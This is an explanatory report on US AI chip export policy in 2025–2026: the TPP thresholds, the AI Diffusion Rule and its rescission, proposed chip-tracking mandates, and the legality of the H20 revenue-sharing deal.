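# Deal-Based AI Chip Export Policy in Trump's Second Term and the Case for Mandatory Chip Features

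## What are chip export controls, and what would a hardware mandate add to them?

Chip export controls are the United States government's rules on which advanced computer chips companies may sell abroad, who may receive them and for what purpose. These chips train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nvidia designs most of them, and AMD is its main American competitor. Since 2022 the government has used the controls chiefly to keep the most powerful of these chips out of China. During President Trump's second term it has also negotiated access through individual deals with companies and foreign governments. Meanwhile, members of Congress have pressed for a legal requirement that sellers be able to show where an exported chip is. This could take the form of a hardware mandate, which is a legal requirement that a chip, or the system around it, have a given security or monitoring capability.

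### How export licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations include a list of controlled goods, each with a code, and a chart of countries. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. Exporters use the list and the chart to check whether sending an item to a given country requires an export license, which is government permission for a particular export that would otherwise be illegal.

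BIS reviews license applications with other departments and publishes in advance the review policy it will apply. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can normally expect a license, while a presumption of denial is close to a ban. Case-by-case review leaves officials free to approve or deny. According to the regulatory text reproduced by CustomsMobile, an applicant for AI chips must state the chips' total computing power and attach a purchase order, and BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on that order. BIS can also attach license conditions, which the exporter or buyer must meet for the license to stay valid.

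Other provisions cover some of the gaps left by a list of goods and countries. An end-use control requires a license because of what the buyer will do with an item, even where the item and the country alone would not. License requirements also depend on ownership, so a chip bound for the Singapore office of a Chinese company needs a license as if it were going to China. BIS issued guidance on this point, which Holland & Knight (2026) summarized in June. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so without this rule a shipment from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese buyer could fall outside US law.

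The present controls date from October 2022, when BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, items for Chinese supercomputers, and chipmaking equipment. A year later, a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the technical test for chips with a simpler one. It also extended the license requirement to dozens of countries besides China, with exemptions for close partners, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated. Applications for China faced a presumption of denial, while most others had a presumption of approval.

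### Total processing performance

The 2023 test rests on a number called total processing performance (TPP), which recurs in most of the later rules. BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. The 2 follows from the industry's habit of counting one multiply-accumulate as two operations. Data sheets already count that way, so in practice one takes the data sheet's trillions of operations per second and multiplies by the number of bits. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the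 highest score counts.

BIS uses a chip's "dense" performance figure, but manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" one, which is typically double because it assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data. Nvidia lists its H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. The dense figure is half of that, 1,979, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The older H100 has the same processor with less memory, and its TPP is the same; Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia preparing a China-focused variant of its B200 Blackwell AI GPU*, rounds both to 16,000. For the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, TechInsights, in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), gives a dense figure of 296 trillion operations per second, which yields a TPP of 2,368. The H200 is therefore about 6.7 times as powerful as the H20 on this measure, but comparing the H200's sparse figure with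 the H20's dense one would double that ratio.

Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* calculated that the B30A, a Blackwell chip then under discussion for the Chinese market, would exceed the control threshold more than 18 times over. The same think tank puts the H200 at almost ten times the limit, so the threshold in that comparison must be 1,600, the lowest in the rule. That would put the B30A's TPP above 28,800.

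| Chip | Dense operations per second (trillions, 8-bit) | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| B30A (Blackwell) | not used here | above 28,800 | above 6 |

A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for the countries on the map. Below that, BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimeters, so that buyers cannot get around the limit with many small, dense chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 needs a license if its density is at least 1.6, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a license if its density is at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, so it needs more than 740 square millimeters of silicon to stay below the 3.2 density limit. Nvidia plainly designed the H20 to fit the rule, but the government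 imposed a license requirement on it anyway in April 2025.

TPP doesn't measure memory, which is the H200's main advantage over the H100. So when BIS made H200 sales in China possible, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it required both a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but the B30A does not.

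BIS has since applied the measure to whole data centers. Its rule of November 19, 2026 created an end-use control on data centers that provide a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That threshold is equivalent to about 758 H200s.

### What a chip could reveal, or refuse to do

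Most export licensing checks happen before a chip ships. Afterwards, the government relies on paperwork, inspections and tips to discover diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export authorization did not allow. Four kinds of chip feature could add to these controls.

Location verification means checking that an exported chip is where it is supposed to be, by inspection, inventory report or electronic signal. According to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET research center, it would help regulators determine where AI chips are at a time when large-scale smuggling undermines the controls. But it would not detect a customer in Beijing remotely using a chip in its approved data center in Malaysia.

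Usage reporting would help there. The chip or its server would record how much computing it did, and perhaps how many other chips it worked with, and the operator would match those records to customers. Tamper evidence is a seal, sensor or cryptographic check that shows whether someone has opened the equipment or altered its software. It doesn't reveal the chip's location or the customer's name, but without it a regulator has to trust that whoever holds the chip hasn't tampered with the other features.

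Limits on use are a bigger step than the other features because they would let the government enforce a condition remotely, not just detect that someone had broken it. For example, a manufacturer could build a processor that slows down unless it receives a new digital permission every few months, or one that will not connect to more than a set number of other processors.

Under the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, whether chips would need a hardware feature would depend on the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, among them periodic on-site audits or inventories. The bill lets Commerce choose among these, so Commerce could comply by sending auditors, with no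 change to any chip.

### Five levels of commitment

A chip feature can be voluntary, or it can be required by a seller's contract term, a license condition, a regulation or a statute, in increasing order of firmness. The most important difference between these commitments is who can withdraw them.

A chipmaker can withdraw a voluntary feature in its next software release without any official's approval. Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, has said that Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could carry out the bill's tracking measures (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account. Even if the account is accurate, saying that it could carry out the measures does not commit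 Nvidia to doing so.

A contract term binds the buyer, who might agree not to resell the chips, or agree to let the seller count them. The buyer and seller can quickly amend the term. The seller can also decline to enforce it against a good customer, and the government, which is not a party to the contract, may never find out.

The government enforces a license condition, but the condition applies to only one license. BIS can quietly change it or leave it out of the next license, because the law generally requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential unless release is in the national interest. Sales that need no license, such as ordinary sales to a German company, carry no license conditions at all. Most sales to Malaysia and Singapore were also in this group until November 2026, when BIS began requiring licenses for them because of the risk of diversion. The mandate in the House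 committee's text would apply to any covered chip that goes to any foreign country, whether or not the sale needs a license.

A regulation binds every exporter, but BIS can undo it by publishing another. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the agency from the usual duties to give notice of a rule, take comments first and delay the effective date. The January 2026 rule on the H200 took effect the day it was published. BIS told Congress's auditors at GAO that it moves quickly to prevent buyers from stockpiling before a rule takes effect (*Export Controls*, 2024). The same exemption also lets BIS loosen controls quickly. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), BIS suspended a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The rule was less than two months old, and BIS suspended it because of trade negotiations with China, according to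 Miller & Chevalier.

BIS can also stop enforcing a regulation without repealing it, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set tiered licensing requirements for AI chips worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally removed most of it only in November 2026. During those eighteen months, exporters had reason to be unsure which older requirements still applied, and Holland & Knight says BIS received questions about the requirement covering companies with Chinese parents.

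Only Congress can repeal a statute, and it needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Repeal usually takes months and often years. But the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would leave much of the substance to BIS, which could revise it as quickly as any other regulation. The bill would give Commerce up to a year to require security mechanisms, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that were feasible when the act became law. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted such a statute. The bill most likely to include one was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The House passed its version on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), and in November three chip-security bills were under consideration for the Senate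 version.

### Deal-based policy and the case for it

Licensing has always involved decisions about single shipments. Under a deal-based, or transactional, policy, the government decides access to chips through individual bargains rather than general published rules. In return, it may get money, investment or a concession in trade talks. For example, in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, a payment he called a tariff, as ABC News reports in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS published the matching regulation five weeks later, which shows that a bargain and a rule can be two stages of the same policy.

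Defenders of the approach value its flexibility. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in the bureau's announcement of the H200 rule that export controls should change as technology does. A fixed threshold is soon outdated when each chip generation is roughly twice as powerful as the last, and officials who negotiate case by case can adjust as the market changes. They also gain leverage, because a president can offer or withhold access to a chip in a negotiation only if no general rule has already settled the matter. Trump refused China the B30A during trade negotiations, according to the Institute for Progress.

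Selling chips abroad also spreads American technology. If foreign developers build on American chips and their software, they stay dependent on American suppliers, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei have a smaller market. Kessler made this argument for exporting the H200, and Trump also cited jobs, manufacturing and revenue for taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

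The first two advantages depend on the government's freedom to change its policy. But an engineer deciding whether to build a security feature into a chip that will ship in two or three years would want to know that the requirement will still apply then.

### Chronology, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- April 2025: The government requires a license for H20 sales to China.
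- May 2025: BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and lawmakers introduce the Chip Security Act.
- May 2025: Trump announces AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.
- August 2025: Nvidia and AMD agree to pay the government 15% of revenue from certain chip sales to China.
- December 8, 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China for a 25% payment.
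- January 15, 2026: BIS moves H200 applications for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- March 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee passes the Chip Security Act.
- July 22, 2026: The House passes its version of the defense bill.
- November 19, 2026: The BIS rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 3, 2026: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testifies before the Senate Banking Committee.

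## What did the AI Diffusion Rule require, and what took its place?

In its last full week, the Biden administration tried to use a single published regulation to set how many advanced AI chips almost every country could buy. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15, and some of the security terms did not apply for another eight months.

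### Country groups and quantity limits

Before the rule, exporting the most powerful data-center chips required a license only for certain countries and for companies with Chinese parent companies. BIS (2025) extended the requirement to every destination, then eased or tightened it depending on where the buyer was located and headquartered.

Eighteen places besides the United States had the best terms, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Buyers based there could get chips without an export license, under a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which had no quantity limit. The buyer signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone based outside the group without BIS's approval. For China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau, BIS kept a presumption of denial.

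All other countries fell into a middle group, which numbered more than 120 according to the investment writer Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The group included India, Israel and Switzerland, and some European Union members, such as Poland and Portugal. BIS would presume approval of license applications for each country until that country's licensed purchases for 2025 through 2027 reached 790,000,000 TPP, or about 50,000 H200s. After that it would deny applications. A government could raise its country's allocation by up to 100% by giving assurances to the United States, but BIS listed no country as having done so when it published the rule.

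Under a separate exception for small buyers, any company outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H200s, if it certified that it had not already used up that amount. BIS counted only licensed chips toward a country's allocation, so a university's small order under this exception would not have reduced what was left for other buyers there.

### Trusted data center operators

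Large operators could avoid the national allocations by becoming validated end users, companies that BIS approves in advance so that suppliers can ship to them without a license for each order. BIS offered two versions of this status for data centers.

The universal version was open to companies headquartered in the United States or the eighteen favored places. One approval let a company build almost anywhere except the embargoed countries and Macau. The company could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the favored places, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H200s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia and 250,000 in all the middle countries combined, with at least 500,000 in the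 United States.

The national version was also open to companies from the middle countries. Each authorization covered one country, and BIS could make it conditional on an agreement with that country's government. Each company could receive a set quantity of chips per country. That limit rose each quarter until 2027, and the chips did not count toward the national allocation.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H200s |
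|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National allocation, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| National allocation with full government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National operator authorization, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National operator authorization, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

By 2027, one approved operator could have held more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary license applicants in its country combined. The rule set the tightest limits on buyers who had not accepted BIS's security terms, which gave large buyers a strong reason to accept them.

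Those terms required an operator to meet the High level of FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The server area could have no windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The operator also had to vet its staff, remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain and keep logs of usage. It had to give BIS a twice-yearly count of the chips at each facility, including those it had lost, resold or moved.

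### The control on model weights

The rule also covered the weights of some AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating that training. BIS created a new code, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish them. It required a license to send these weights anywhere in the world, with a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside the favored group. Companies from the favored group could store weights in most other countries under a license exception if the facility met the main security terms.

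BIS based the threshold on the computation used to train a model. The control did not apply to a model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best openly published model, so more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved.

Approved operators also needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model outside the favored countries, or to rent chips to a company from outside those countries to train one. They did not need permission to fine-tune such a model with up to 25% of the original training computation, or to let foreign customers use it over the internet. BIS extended its jurisdiction to weights produced abroad on controlled American chips so that developers could not escape the control by training overseas.

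### Did the rule require anything of the chip?

The regulatory text did not require any feature in the chip itself, so a chipmaker could have complied without changing its products. But two of the provisions for data centers were closely related to chip features.

BIS asked applicants for the national authorization to describe how they could verify that their chips had not left the approved country, and gave "ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example. A ping is a short message that a computer answers at once. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the computer can't be far away. BIS thus invited applicants to use electronic location verification, but did not require it or set a standard of accuracy. BIS did not ask the same question of applicants for the universal authorization, who would have included the largest American cloud companies.

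The other provision was firmer and required every approved operator to install "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering". An operator could plausibly have met this requirement with sensors on its server cabinets, but it was still a binding, if limited, hardware mandate for the equipment around the chip. It applied only to companies that chose to seek the authorization, and they had until January 15, 2026 to comply.

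When the rule was removed, supporters of chip features therefore lost a way to get a requirement for chips, although the rule itself had not imposed one. Operators wanted large allocations, BIS controlled the allocations, and under the regulation national applicants might have to meet further requirements depending on their location. BIS could have made location verification one of these without a new statute. It had less freedom with the big cloud companies, because the regulation barred it from adding conditions to an initial universal authorization beyond those already listed.

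National quotas would also have made a chip's location more important. To enforce a ceiling for each country, regulators would have needed to know which country a chip was in, even if it had not gone to China.

### Objections and defense

Nvidia was the most prominent company to speak out against the rule, according to the research firm Kharon. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The Trump administration took up their objections when it dropped the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

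The percentage limits would have complicated planning for cloud companies. A company planning a data center in Brazil would have had to consider its chips in every other country, since selling or retiring some in the United States could push its foreign share over a limit. Gayed, who favors the repeal, adds that the quotas drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. This was the most serious criticism of the rule, because the rule was meant to preserve American influence. But BIS never enforced the quotas, so any such negotiations were a reaction to the prospect of them.

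BIS defended the rule in its preamble on national security grounds. It cited intelligence assessments that advanced AI could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and argued that the same technology could bring large benefits if vetted companies used it under secure conditions. On this view, the authorizations mattered as much as the restrictions because they would allow chips to spread safely. BIS also cited the Export Control Reform Act's call for "transparent, predictable, and timely" rules as a reason for delaying compliance.

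Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written for the think tank CSIS, made the separate geographic argument that data centers tend to go where power is cheap, infrastructure is easy to build and governments offer incentives. Some of those countries may not share American priorities and may be hard to shield from Beijing's influence. The percentages for American cloud companies addressed this by requiring them to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, whatever the price of electricity elsewhere.

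Second-tier countries had a stronger complaint about unequal treatment than about the number of chips they could buy. An operator in Poland that accepted the security terms could have bought a great many chips. But however many it bought, it would still have needed the US government's approval for something a German competitor could do with a certificate.

### Why non-enforcement was not repeal

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would publish a notice rescinding the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS also issued three guidance documents with the announcement, none of which required chipmakers to add features to their chips. One warned that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could violate American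 export controls. Another said that supplying chips or cloud services to train models for Chinese companies might require a license, and the third advised exporters on preventing diversion.

A regulation that an agency stops enforcing stays in the Code of Federal Regulations and remains law. BIS could in principle have resumed enforcement, and exporters had only a press release to rely on. The Commerce Department published two versions of that release, writing on its website that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

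Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect so that Congress can reject them. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026), GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal a regulation. But it found that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was final and was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

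Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion, as agencies often do when they set priorities. GAO distinguished Commerce's action from cases where the underlying legal obligation remains. When the Education Department gave student borrowers a year of leniency, for example, payments remained due and interest continued to accrue. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside a whole regulation for everyone, and had told GAO that this would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO's argument is persuasive, but it changed little in practice because BIS still did not enforce the rule.

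The more damaging confusion concerned the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. For the strongest chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement from its own section of the regulations to the section containing the new worldwide license requirement, as Holland & Knight explains. This made sense at the time because the worldwide requirement covered Chinese subsidiaries too. But once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, an exporter selling to a Chinese company's Malaysian office could check the original section and find a license requirement only for weaker chips.

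BIS answered on May 31, 2026 that the requirement had remained in force throughout, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Trump administration officials disagreed among themselves about whether there had ever been a gap, according to a Bloomberg account cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS has the better reading if setting aside the 2025 changes revived the earlier text. But exporters had to work that out from an outdated version of the regulations, and BIS took a year to confirm it. Pillsbury, another law firm, says companies were left to make compliance decisions based on their own view of the risk.

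### The replacements

No single framework replaced the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration first made agreements with individual countries, beginning with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. The rule had also let governments negotiate, but it published in advance what a country could gain, at most a doubled chip allocation. The new agreements had no such published terms, and any technical safeguards in them would bind only the parties.

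In July 2025 Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, directed Commerce to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers, from chips and data center equipment to models and applications. The government would then support the packages it selected, for instance with loans and loan guarantees. The program doesn't license exports, so participants must still comply with export controls. Each package must include security measures for its AI models and systems, but the order doesn't require location verification or any other chip feature.

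BIS meanwhile worked on a replacement regulation titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". The title referred to a July 2025 White House plan that recommended that Commerce explore location verification for advanced chips. The regulation's official description was vaguer, referring only to a "more streamlined framework" for secure exports. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking.

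Press reports in early 2026 described a draft that would have tied large chip exports to investment in the United States. The timing suggests that this was the withdrawn rule or an earlier version of it, but BIS never published the text, and no one has publicly confirmed the link. The reported condition was financial, and it is unclear whether the draft also included any technical requirement. The investment condition would have turned a common feature of the administration's individual deals into a general rule.

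BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It rescinded the worldwide license requirement, restored the older country-based one, and removed the control on model weights. It also added controls on remote access and on five countries with a high risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes that two parts of the 2025 rule survived. One is a license exception for companies that make or store chips bound for customers outside the embargoed countries. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which could bring chips from Nvidia's Taiwanese suppliers under a future chip requirement.

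According to Gayed, BIS also deleted the authorization for data center operators. That authorization included the requirement to detect tampering and the question about ping times, so BIS removed both without ever applying either.

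## How did the H20 revenue share work, and was it lawful?

About a month before BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the government restricted the H20, the main AI chip Nvidia could still sell in China without a license. In July 2025 it decided to allow sales again. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the newly permitted chip sales in China. The arrangement drew immediate legal objections and seems to have raised little money, if any.

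### From ban to bargain

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. The chip has far less processing power than the H200, but Outlook Business' *Nvidia Faces $5.5Bn Charge as US Export Restrictions Hit H20 AI Chips* describes it as comparable to Nvidia's better chips at inference (running a model after training). The article estimates that Nvidia earned between $12 billion and $15 billion from the H20 in 2024.

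On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Officials were concerned that Chinese companies could use the chips in supercomputers. That week, the Institute for Progress argued that the Chinese technology company Tencent had very likely already done so, in breach of existing controls.

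BIS restricted the H20 through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that particular products need a license. It left its published thresholds unchanged, and the H20 still met them. Nvidia later said the letter covered the H20 and any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips). TPP measures neither, so the letter addressed a gap in the 2023 rule, but only companies that received such letters had to comply.

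Nvidia (2025) announced in May that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on April 27. It also recorded a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. AMD faced a similar restriction on its MI308 and reported about $800 million in related charges the following quarter (AMD, 2025).

The administration reversed the ban on July 14, according to Windows Central (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming sales was part of negotiations with China over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. He described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best chip" and argued that the United States benefits when Chinese firms rely on American technology (The Sun Malaysia). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had argued that month that strict controls gave Huawei an opening (The National, 2025). Trump later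 called the chip "obsolete" (Fortune, 2025).

These reasons are compatible only if the H20 was good enough to compete with Huawei's chips but not good enough to help China much at the frontier of AI. That view was defensible, because the H20 was weak at training but strong at inference. But none of these reasons required Nvidia to pay the government.

The payment became public in August. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House in the first full week of the month, and the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licenses that Friday, August 8, according to DW. On Sunday, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* that both companies had agreed to the payment to secure licenses. Trump confirmed it on Monday and said he had originally wanted 20%, according to the Associated Press' *US will get a 15% cut of Nvidia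 and AMD chip sales* (2025).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China (Fortune, 2025). Without the license requirement, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April, and a 15% share of that would have been about $1.1 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

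### What the companies sold and whether they paid

Nvidia received its licenses before it had any written obligation to pay. In its filing for the quarter that ended July 27, Nvidia (2025) said officials had expressed "an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the licenses.

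Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in an interview that Nvidia had its licenses and did not have to pay "until I see something that is a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. Nvidia also warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue could expose the company to lawsuits and help competitors that had no such arrangement.

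Three months later, Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 revenue under the August licenses. By then officials expected "15% or more" of that revenue, but there was still no regulation. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's next annual report, puts the total at about $60 million and discusses the H20 licenses, but doesn't mention a 15% payment. If Nvidia had paid 15% on every licensed sale, it would have owed about $9 million, less than 1% of what the Inquirer's example implied for a single quarter.

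AMD sold more, reporting about $390 million in MI308 revenue from China for the fourth quarter of 2025. A 15% share of that would be about $58 million. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, had said in December 2025 that AMD had licenses for some MI308s and was prepared to pay the 15% if it shipped them, which BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025) called a tax. It is unclear whether AMD paid, or under what legal document.

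So even if the two companies had paid in full, the government would have collected less than $70 million on these sales. The arrangement had no published text, and its public terms don't settle basic questions such as when payment was due or what would happen if a company refused. The policy had been announced at a press conference, and Nvidia's finance department was reasonably waiting for more than that.

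### Beijing's response

Nvidia's sales fell so far short mainly because the Chinese government didn't want its companies to buy the chip. In late August 2025, Nvidia still hoped to sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in one quarter if the political problems eased, according to Capital Brief, but it sold about $50 million worth.

China's internet regulator had already questioned Nvidia about whether anyone could track or disable the H20 remotely, and Nvidia denied that anyone could. In November, Nvidia said the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from domestic competitors and had restricted them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data center products, including those designed for China to comply with American export limits.

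On September 15, Chinese antitrust regulators preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken the terms on which China had approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Those terms required Nvidia to treat Chinese customers fairly, and the regulators objected that it had offered them degraded products, although American law prevented it from selling better ones in China. Nvidia concluded that it could not create a competitive data center chip for China that both governments would approve.

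Nvidia has an interest in blaming governments for weak sales, but its H20 sales outside China, where Beijing had no say, support its account. It sold about $650 million of the chips to one unrestricted customer in the quarter that ended in July, more than ten times its licensed sales in China over the next six months.

AMD's larger sales are harder to explain if China was generally refusing to buy. Su said customers placed the MI308 orders earlier in 2025 and AMD shipped them in the fourth quarter, after the US government approved a license (Sun (2026)). Those orders may have predated the Chinese campaign against the H20, or Beijing may have cared less about a smaller supplier. Su declined to forecast much further revenue from China.

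Beijing's response weakened the main arguments for the deal. Lutnick and Sacks had argued that selling the H20 would keep Chinese developers on American technology, but that depended on the Chinese government letting them buy it. Without those sales, the 15% revenue share would also raise no money.

### The ban on license fees

The simplest legal objection is based on the Export Control Reform Act, which provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export license application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)). In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Dong (2026) argues that the revenue share was plainly such a fee because it applied to the sales that the licenses authorized. Dong, a former litigator, works for a legal advocacy group on science and technology.

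The administration could argue that the fee ban only stops BIS from charging exporters for processing an application, such as a filing fee or a charge for officials' time, and that a share of later sales is a different kind of payment. The ban's text gives this argument some support, since it refers to the stages of an application but not to the sales that follow.

But "in connection with" is broad. If officials would have turned down an application from a company that refused to pay, the promise to pay was part of how they considered it. Thea Kendler, a former senior export control official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process". Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser at a trade association, asked whether the arrangement was part of the licensing process that the April letters had started.

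Even if the payment was not a license fee, it could also be challenged as a tax. Only Congress can levy taxes, and the executive needs a statute to collect one. Dong relies on *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, a 1974 case about charges on cable companies, in which the Supreme Court distinguished a fee for a particular service from a charge that raises general revenue. Trump's account puts the 15% in the second category, because he said he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something", which describes revenue rather than the cost of reviewing an application.

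### The ban on export taxes

The Export Clause in Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The framers included it partly to reassure southern states that Congress would not tax their crops. Unlike the fee ban, the clause binds Congress as well as the president.

Two Supreme Court cases determine most of what the clause means today. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the government had collected a 4% federal tax on the premiums IBM paid foreign insurers to cover shipments to its foreign subsidiaries. The tax wasn't aimed at exports, and the government argued that the clause should allow a general tax that treats exports no worse than other goods. The Court refused to create that exception. It also left in place *Thames & Mersey* (1915), which had treated a tax on insuring exports as equivalent to a tax on the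 exports themselves. The revenue share would be easier to challenge than the IBM tax in one respect, because it applied only to sales to China.

*United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) concerned a charge of 0.125% on the value of cargo passing through American ports. The government called it a user fee that paid for harbor maintenance. The Court accepted that the government may charge exporters for services, but held unanimously that this charge was a tax when it fell on exports, because the value of a ship's cargo is a poor guide to how much the ship uses the harbor. That use depends on things like the ship's size and how long it stays.

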